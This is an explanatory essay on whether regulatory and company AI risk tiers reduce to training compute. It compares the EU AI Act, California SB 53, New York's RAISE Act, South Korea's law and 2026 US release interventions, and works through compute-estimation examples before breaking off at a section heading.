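# Do AI risk tiers reduce to training compute and a few test scores?

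## What risk tiers are for, and how they can come to rest on one number

A risk tier is a category that a law or an AI company assigns to a model, with duties or safeguards attached. The developer of a high-tier model may have to notify a government, test the model for dangerous abilities, guard its files against theft or delay its release, while the developer of a low-tier model has far fewer obligations. The European Union and California have written tiers into law, and the largest AI companies have adopted their own.

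Strict duties take money and time to meet, and most models could not do severe harm, so regulators look for the few that might. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons for treating the most capable models separately: dangerous abilities can appear in them unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse once the public has access, and copies can spread quickly, beyond the reach of any safeguard. The paper also supported clear exemptions for small and academic developers, whose models add very little to the overall risk.

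Sixteen companies accepted a version of this reasoning at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, when they promised to set thresholds above which they would treat severe risks as intolerable unless safeguards reduced them. The promise did not specify what the thresholds should be based on. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a company could use its model's capabilities, an estimate of the risk itself, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

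The natural way to set a tier is to estimate the risk itself, as some industries do. US aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate that chance from decades of flights and failures, but AI developers have no comparable record. Koessler and her co-authors judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. Regulators and companies therefore use a proxy, something easy to observe, in place of the risk.

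### From training inputs to harm

The path from building a model to somebody getting hurt has five links: training inputs, general capability, dangerous capability, conditions of use, and harm.

Training inputs are the computation, data and algorithms that go into a model. More or better inputs usually increase a model's general capability, meaning its skill across many kinds of task. Part of that skill may amount to a dangerous capability, meaning one that could enable severe harm, chiefly in biology, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Whether harm follows depends on the conditions of use: who can access the model, which safeguards are in place, how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets defend themselves.

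Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe much the same path as a series of correlations. The amount of computation correlates with how well a model predicts text, prediction correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call computation "a very crude proxy for risk". Nobody has measured the last correlation, but suppose for illustration that each one is 0.8, which most social scientists would call strong, and that each quantity affects only the next one. In the simplest linear case the correlations multiply, and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51, so computation would account for roughly a quarter of the variation in risk.

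Some dangers don't depend on general capability. Anderljung and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that researchers used to search for toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, although it was a narrow tool without a language model's broad skills.

Conditions of use can matter as much as anything inside the model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as a product:

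expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They compute this with and without the AI model, take the difference, and multiply it by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public online service and less than 1 for restricted access. It can be more than 1 for open weights, which anyone can download, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers.

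In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. A new model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, which brings the harm to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. If restricted access multiplies that added harm by 0.2 and open weights multiply it by 2, the same model, with the same training and test scores, adds $5 million in the first case and $50 million in the second. Anterola and colleagues concede that their evidence is weakest on this factor for how a model is released, and for biology they found too little evidence to set any number.

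*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a formula in which the chance of a harmful event is the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, times the chance that harm follows if they do. Murray and colleagues object that company frameworks set thresholds for capability alone, which covers only the first factor.

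### Where each proxy enters

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would need over 50,000 such chips for that week. Training compute excludes the computation used when a model answers questions, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists among the factors that have grown in relative importance.

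Parameter count is the number of adjustable values in a model, though some models use only part of them for each piece of text. Like training compute, it measures an input to the model and comes at the start of the chain.

Pretraining loss enters a step later, between inputs and general capability. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A loss figure means little unless we know what text it was measured on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured 13 of its models on one fixed dataset from its own codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief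 scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to compare models this way and to build shared safety standards on the result. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), points out that the measure does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

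A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Its tasks determine whether it bears on general capability, as a school mathematics test does, or on a dangerous capability, as a simulated break-in to a company network does. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, which usually stands for general capability. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on the group's index, with an uncertainty range of roughly 152 to 158.

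None of these numbers measures the conditions in which a model is used. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. Heim and Koessler see a trade-off in choosing a metric, since metrics closer to harm are harder to measure.

### Missed models and false alarms

When tiers rest on a proxy, a dangerous model can end up in the low tier (a missed model) or a harmless one in the high tier (a false alarm). Lawyers call rules that produce the first error under-inclusive and rules that produce the second over-inclusive.

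The ten models below are invented. The rule puts every model above 10^25 FLOP in the high tier.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Dangerous in fact? | Tier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^23 | no | low | correct |
| B | 6 × 10^23 | no | low | correct |
| C | 2 × 10^24 | yes | low | missed model |
| D | 3 × 10^24 | no | low | correct |
| E | 5 × 10^24 | no | low | correct |
| F | 8 × 10^24 | no | low | correct |
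| G | 2 × 10^25 | no | high | false alarm |
| H | 4 × 10^25 | yes | high | correct |
| I | 9 × 10^25 | no | high | false alarm |
| J | 2 × 10^26 | yes | high | correct |

The rule classifies seven of the ten models correctly, misses one dangerous model and raises two false alarms. A regulator who put all ten in the low tier would also get seven right, but would miss every dangerous model. When danger is rare, the number of correct classifications is a poor measure of whether a rule protects anyone.

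Moving the line reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 10^24 FLOP, the rule catches model C and misses no dangerous models, but it raises five false alarms. At 10^26, it raises no false alarms but misses two dangerous models. The best line depends on how bad each error is. In this example, the lowest line is best if a missed model is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, and the highest is best if it is less than twice as bad. The middle line is best only if a missed model is between two and three times as bad.

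Real regulators face the same trade-off. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute that several harmful campaigns would need with the compute used for ordinary work such as call-centre transcription, spam detection and protein structure prediction. Limits low enough to block the campaigns would also disrupt much of the ordinary work.

### Three ways a tier can reduce to a proxy

In the simplest case, the rule sets the tier using only one number. Anyone who reads the rule can see that the tier reduces to that number, and a developer who knows the number for its model can tell which tier the model is in.

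Officials may also apply only one of the many criteria a text lists. For example, a law might require a regulator to weigh compute, number of users, autonomy and test results, but the regulator may have only ever acted on compute. The text is then misleading, and one has to look at the regulator's decisions to see how the tiers work. The unused criteria still have some value because the regulator could start applying them without a new law.

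The reduction to one number is hardest to see when an assessor applies many criteria that move together. Suppose a company tests every model in biology, hacking and AI research, and every model so far has either passed all three tests or failed all three. Any one of the tests would have produced the same tiers. The reduction comes from the models rather than from a shortcut in the assessment, so an assessor can detect it only by comparing the scores. It also lasts only as long as new models resemble the old ones. A model with strong biology and weak hacking would break the pattern, and the company would then need more than one test to assign its tier.

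We can test all three cases by asking how often someone who knew only a model's value on the proxy could name the tier that the law or company gave it. In the table above, they would be right ten times out of ten, because the rule consists of the proxy. But the tier matches the danger in only seven of the ten. How far a tier reduces to a proxy is a separate question from how well the proxy tracks danger, and complete reduction would do no harm if the proxy were good enough.

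The score needs a baseline here too. If 90 of 100 models are in the low tier, someone who always guesses "low" without knowing the proxy is right 90 times. If knowing the proxy raises that to 97, it removes seven of the ten errors, a share of 0.7. Statisticians call this share Goodman and Kruskal's lambda. It is 0 when the proxy doesn't reduce errors and 1 when it eliminates them.

The choice of models also matters. A sample full of tiny models makes almost any proxy look decisive, because nobody would have put them in the high tier anyway. Models near the tier threshold are the informative cases, because two criteria that agree over the field as a whole may well disagree there.

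### The 2023 origin of the compute trigger

Early proposals presented a single compute threshold as one option among several. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues described "one simple approach," which was to treat any broadly capable model as potentially dangerous if its training took more than some amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP. They estimated that such a run would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone. The threshold was simple and objective, and developers could work out before training whether they would cross it. Those who crossed it could probably afford to comply.

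The paper also anticipated that a fixed compute threshold would become outdated. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so models below the threshold would grow more dangerous every year. The paper suggested that a formula might lower the threshold over time, much as US law adjusts sums of money for inflation. It made no definite recommendation and found none of its options fully satisfying.

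A US executive order that October, since rescinded, used the same figure of 10^26 as a trigger for reporting to the government. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observed in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that by early 2025 compute had become "the common initial metric" for picking out models that need more oversight. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

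## How laws decide which models face the strictest duties

The EU, California, New York and South Korea all use training compute as the number that first brings a model under their strictest rules, but they attach different conditions to it. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists benchmark results, revenue, number of users, type of use and parameter count as alternatives. The US federal government has instead held back particular models since June 2026, without publishing a numerical threshold.

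### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models in the higher tier, called systemic risk models, must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce each model's risks across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-source developers lose their exemptions once a model enters this tier. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, the office can fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover or ask the provider to withdraw a model from the market.

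Compute also helps decide which models enter the lower tier. Under the guidelines explained in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much compute. The Commission allows exceptions for models above the threshold that can do only narrow tasks and for models below it that can do many. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP.

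Article 51 defines the higher tier. In the consolidated text of July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs there if it meets either of two conditions:

- (a) it has "high impact capabilities", which the assessor evaluates with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks;
- (b) the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in (a).

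The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard depends on what the best models can do at the time. Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide courts in reading it.

The article mentions compute only in its second paragraph. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. This presumption moves the burden of proof from the Commission to the provider, which has to show that the model does not belong in the tier.

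A model can meet condition (a) without crossing 10^25 FLOP. If a model trained on 5 × 10^24 FLOP equalled the best models on the market, it would have high-impact capabilities by definition, and its provider would have to report it. But the statute specifies no benchmark or score. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and until it does, providers have no official figure to compare their results with. In its FAQ, the Commission calls (a) the "compute threshold condition" and ties the duty to notify to the compute threshold alone. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, still describes the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

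### Notification and rebuttal

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting condition (a), or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends. The Act's reason, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, is that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance. No comparable forecast exists for a benchmark score. If a provider does not notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model another way, the Commission can place the model in the tier itself.

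A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the European Commission about its model. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the higher tier.

The timing favours the regulator. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider, but if it rejects the rebuttal, they apply from the day the model met the threshold. A company that files a weak rebuttal and ignores the duties while it waits would be in breach for the whole period.

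Lawyers disagree about what a provider has to disprove. Article 51, read literally, makes high capability sufficient for the higher tier. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats high capability as necessary but not sufficient, because the Act defines systemic risk separately. On this view, a model could match the best in the world and still belong in the lower tier if it posed no large-scale danger. Under the Commission's FAQ, a provider may argue either that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones or that it poses no systemic risk for another reason. The provider bears the burden of proof in both cases, so doubts about the evidence count against it.

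### Designation and the seven criteria

Condition (b) exists for models that compute would miss. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists what the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the dataset;
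- training compute, or a stand-in such as the cost, time or energy that training required;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
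- the number of registered end-users.

The Annex gives its criteria no weights or passing marks. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment", so a model could score low on several criteria and still be designated. The 10,000-user figure determines only whether a model has a high impact through its reach, which isn't enough by itself to put the model in the tier.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* counts only one criterion as connected to compute. That is formally correct, but developers who use more parameters or more data usually need more compute, so the first three criteria, which all describe what went into the model, will often give similar results. The benchmark criterion could include tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, and the mention of biological sequences suggests a particular danger. The two user criteria cover part of the conditions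 of use. The list omits the provider's safeguards and whether anyone can download the model's weights.

After six months, a designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Act therefore has a remedy for each kind of error. Designation can catch a missed model, and rebuttal can release a false alarm. By December 2026 the Commission had announced no use of either. Its account of the AI Office's first year mentions information from providers and technical dialogues about compliance, but no designation. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* <br>

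A 2026 paper was still urging the Commission in May to designate a protein model trained on 10^24 FLOP. The scientific panel first met only shortly before August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so it has had little time to issue the expert alerts that can lead to designation.

The public might also not learn of a successful rebuttal. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the higher tier, and a model whose provider won its case would be absent from it. Compute is the only criterion publicly known to have put a model in the tier, so in practice the tier has reduced to that one number so far. The public record is short, and a single Commission decision could change the pattern.

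The Commission doesn't seem to be in a hurry to work on the criteria for designation. Luca Bertuzzi, a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, saw an internal document on the Commission's priorities for the year and reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that the Commission had moved this work down the list.

### Should the EU's line move?

Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this by delegated act, without new legislation. In a set of questions and answers, it mentions two options, changing the value or adding further thresholds, and estimates that a training run at the current threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

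France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the threshold was based on technology from two and a half years earlier and that many more models were about to cross it.

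The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made targeted changes to the AI Act. The Commission's consolidated text, which marks altered passages, shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52, so the 10^25 figure, the two-week deadline and the rebuttal procedure remain the same. The amendment's best-known change, a delay to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, concerns a separate part of the Act that classifies systems by their use.

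Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on what the tier is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models. As those models improve, one trained on just over 10^25 FLOP falls further behind them, and including it looks more and more like a false positive, which supports a higher threshold. But a model's ability to help with a cyberattack doesn't shrink because a rival has become better at it. If the tier exists to catch models above some fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested. France and Germany's position fits the Act's definition of capability, but it fits less well with the duties in the higher tier, which concern large-scale harm.

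### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses a higher compute threshold and a simpler structure. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text held in the AGORA archive, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

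All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

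The law uses compute and revenue, not its definition of catastrophic risk, to decide which models it covers. It defines that risk as a foreseeable contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving weapons assistance, unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks by the model, or loss of control. Large developers then set their own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk in their frameworks. State officials can't extend the law to a model trained on 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the compute threshold, even if its test results are alarming. The law also gives developers no way to exempt a model above the threshold by showing that it is harmless.

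Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs implies that, if Anthropic counts operations as the statute does, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic could still be a large frontier developer because of a bigger training run, but the duty to publish risk assessments before release applies to frontier models. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it listed the compute threshold among the areas lawmakers should build on.

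In the law's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. It also told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can only recommend changes, so moving the threshold takes a new law.

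The instructions for that review favor simple proxies. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first two points, as Anderljung and colleagues had argued. A capability test does badly on the first because developers can't run it before they train the model. Compute does less well on outside verification, since the developer holds the records of the training run.

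New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also sets a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed that June judged a developer's size by whether it had spent $100 million in total on compute. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

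The revenue test, unlike the compute threshold, indicates whether a company can afford lawyers, auditors and security staff. It reveals little about what the company's model can do. Because both conditions must hold, the revenue test can only make the strictest tier smaller. It spares small firms, but it also means lighter duties for a start-up that trains a very powerful model before it has many customers. In the EU the conditions are alternatives, so each one adds models to the tier.

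### South Korea and the rescinded US order

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has two tracks. One covers "high-impact" AI and depends on the area of use, such as health care, energy or hiring. The other places safety duties on developers of systems whose training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP, a threshold the government sets by decree. The decree also requires that the system use the most advanced technology and that its risks could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. A system below the compute threshold is not subject to these safety duties, even if it meets the other conditions.

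US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, came before all of these laws and had already separated its definition from its reporting trigger. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" by several features, including broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, and high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security. But its interim technical conditions for reporting to the government were compute figures. Developers had to report models trained on more than 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

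The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The later laws did not copy this. A specialised biological model can be dangerous with far less compute than a chatbot needs, and a separate threshold accounts for that without requiring any test of the model. This approach works only for dangers that regulators have anticipated and can tie to a type of training data. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

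The table compares the criteria in each text with the ones that have decided, or will decide, which models face the strictest duties.

| Rule | Criteria named | Criteria used |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities; compute above 10^25 FLOP as a presumption; seven criteria for designation | Compute, with no announced designation or successful rebuttal |
| California SB 53 | Compute above 10^26; revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Both, automatically |
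| New York RAISE Act | Compute above 10^26; revenue above $500 million | Both, from January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Compute of 10^26; advanced technology; serious possible effects | Compute first, and the other two only above the line |
| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Parameters, breadth and dangerous performance in the definition; compute in the reporting rule | Compute, with a lower line for biological models |

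### The argument over a federal line

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026).

The compute threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of California's. Given what Kaplan later disclosed, a federal law with California's threshold would not have covered most of Anthropic's releases that year. The spending test is also new, and it covers a company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has hardly any sales. California's revenue test would put such a company in the category with lighter duties.

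David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the 10^25 threshold in the draft bill that Anthropic later circulated, saying it would cover small firms. Four invented companies show when that would happen, assuming for simplicity that all their revenue comes from AI.

| Company | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue | Research spending | EU | California | Anthropic's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
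| W | 8 × 10^24 | $50 billion | $10 billion | lower tier unless designated | not covered | not covered |
| X | 3 × 10^25 | $40 million | $90 million | higher tier unless it rebuts | not covered | not covered |
| Y | 3 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | higher tier unless it rebuts | not covered | covered |
| Z | 3 × 10^26 | $100 million | $2 billion | higher tier unless it rebuts | covered, lighter duties | covered |

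Sacks's objection concerns firms like Company X, which would face the same tests as the largest laboratories if the law used only the compute line. The Commission estimates that a training run of this size costs tens of millions of euros, so such firms can exist, and they will become more common if computing gets cheaper. The size tests in Anthropic's June proposal exempt X, and they resolve most of the objection as long as they stay in the bill. They don't resolve it for a company like Z, which has little revenue and might well call itself a start-up, but a firm that spends $2 billion a year on research can afford an outside evaluation.

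The size tests can also miss dangerous models from small firms. If a company released the weights of a dangerous model, having few customers would not reduce the harm. A legislator who wanted to protect small firms and still cover that model would need a way to designate it, as the EU has.

### American release decisions since June 2026

While Congress debated thresholds, the Trump administration began to intervene directly in model releases. In early June the president signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Its two main parts, according to Just Security, are a clearinghouse for sharing information about software vulnerabilities and a "voluntary framework" under which developers would let the government review frontier models. Lawfare reported in October that the framework would give officials access up to 30 days before release. The order states that it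 does not create mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed it without authority from Congress.

On 12 June the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Both models became available again on 1 July.

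OpenAI then confirmed, on 26 June, that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. According to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, OpenAI had not planned this restriction and added it at the White House's request. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took OpenAI's case as evidence that the government was applying a new policy to the industry and had not singled out Anthropic.

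The administration has published no numerical criterion for these decisions, whether in compute, parameters or test scores. In early August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In early November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", as quoted by PYMNTS.

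These decisions are the clearest exception to the rule that compute sets the tier, but they don't prove that officials judged each model's risk. The models officials held back were all among the newest and strongest from two leading companies, so training compute, benchmark scores or the developers' names might each have been enough to predict the outcome. To tell these explanations apart, we would need cases where they predict different outcomes, such as a release the government allowed despite very high compute or stopped despite low compute. An unpublished rule could even contain a compute threshold.

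Officials used their discretion to change who could use GPT-5.6. Access is one of the conditions of use that no compute threshold measures, and the compute laws don't address it.

That flexibility leaves developers uncertain. A company planning its next training run can work out today whether it will cross the EU and California thresholds, but it cannot work out whether the US government will let it release the model. RANE also warns that the federal restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

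## How training compute and parameter count are calculated

Few developers publish a compute figure, but anyone who knows a language model's size and how much text went into its training can estimate one. The standard formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is the unit in which a model reads text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Active parameters are those the model uses to process each token. Each training step has two passes, which together take about 6 operations per active parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how the error depends on both the parameters and the intermediate results, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 operations.

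*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula to the European Commission for most training runs. The formula omits the computation that relates each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text but is usually small.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

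Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. Chips run below peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an image model took 200,000 chip-hours to train on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

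Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles peak speed, and the guidelines count an operation the same at any precision. A developer that switches can therefore reach a compute threshold in about half the chip-hours.

### Two worked examples

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which accounts for the very long texts in about 5% of the training, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

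The hardware method gives a rough check. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so the figure is plausible.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its parameters into groups and sends each token through only a few of them. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

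The size of DeepSeek's cluster supports the lower figure. The company used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Even at the faster 8-bit speed and 60% utilisation, 6 × 10^25 operations would have taken these chips more than nine months. Performing 3.3 × 10^24 operations would have taken about 16 days, or 47 days at 20% utilisation.

The two models also show why parameter count alone is a weak proxy. DeepSeek-V3 has two-thirds more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but took less than a tenth of the compute to train. It would rank above Llama under a rule based on total parameters but far below it under one based on active parameters. The EU's designation criteria include "the number of parameters" without specifying total or active.

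Even for models that use all their parameters, the parameter count doesn't reflect the amount of training data. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another model had only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the smaller model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. Further training can also change what a model does without changing its parameter count.

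For open-weight models, parameter count is easier to check than training compute. Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters, but the file doesn't record how much computation was used to train it.

### Which operations count

The formula describes pre-training, the first stage of training, as a single run on a fixed body of text. According to an article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers have since put more computation into later stages and into preparing the training data, so the total depends more and more on which computation the rules count.

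Under the Act's recitals, training compute includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The Commission's guidelines expand this into a rule that providers should count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. The guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. American rules are less detailed. The table compares the guidelines with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the rescinded Executive Order 14110.

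| Use of computation | EU guidelines | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Included | Included in California; disputed under the rescinded order |
| Making synthetic data | Included unless the data are public | Not mentioned in California; left out of the rescinded order |
| Training a larger model to distil from | Left out | Not mentioned in California; New York's June 2025 text covered some distilled models |
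| Fine-tuning by another firm | New provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | California adds fine-tuning to the original run and has no one-third rule |
| Model expansion | Starting model's compute included | Unclear in the rescinded order |
| Computation at the time of use | Left out | Left out |

Reinforcement learning falls under the guidelines' general rule because it changes the model's parameters, although the guidelines do not name it. During this stage, the model writes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Writing the attempts resembles making private training data, so the computation it takes should count too. The guidelines leave out the computation used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts. Epoch AI objects that training a reward model can take a lot of computation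 and largely determines what the main model learns.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always move a model across a threshold. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which started from DeepSeek-V3, used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. That brings the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below 10^25.

Specialists disagreed on whether the rescinded US order counted compute used after pre-training. Epoch AI read it as adding the compute from pre-training and later training together. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. They warned that a developer could avoid the threshold by training a model in two stages, each below it.

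### Synthetic data and distillation

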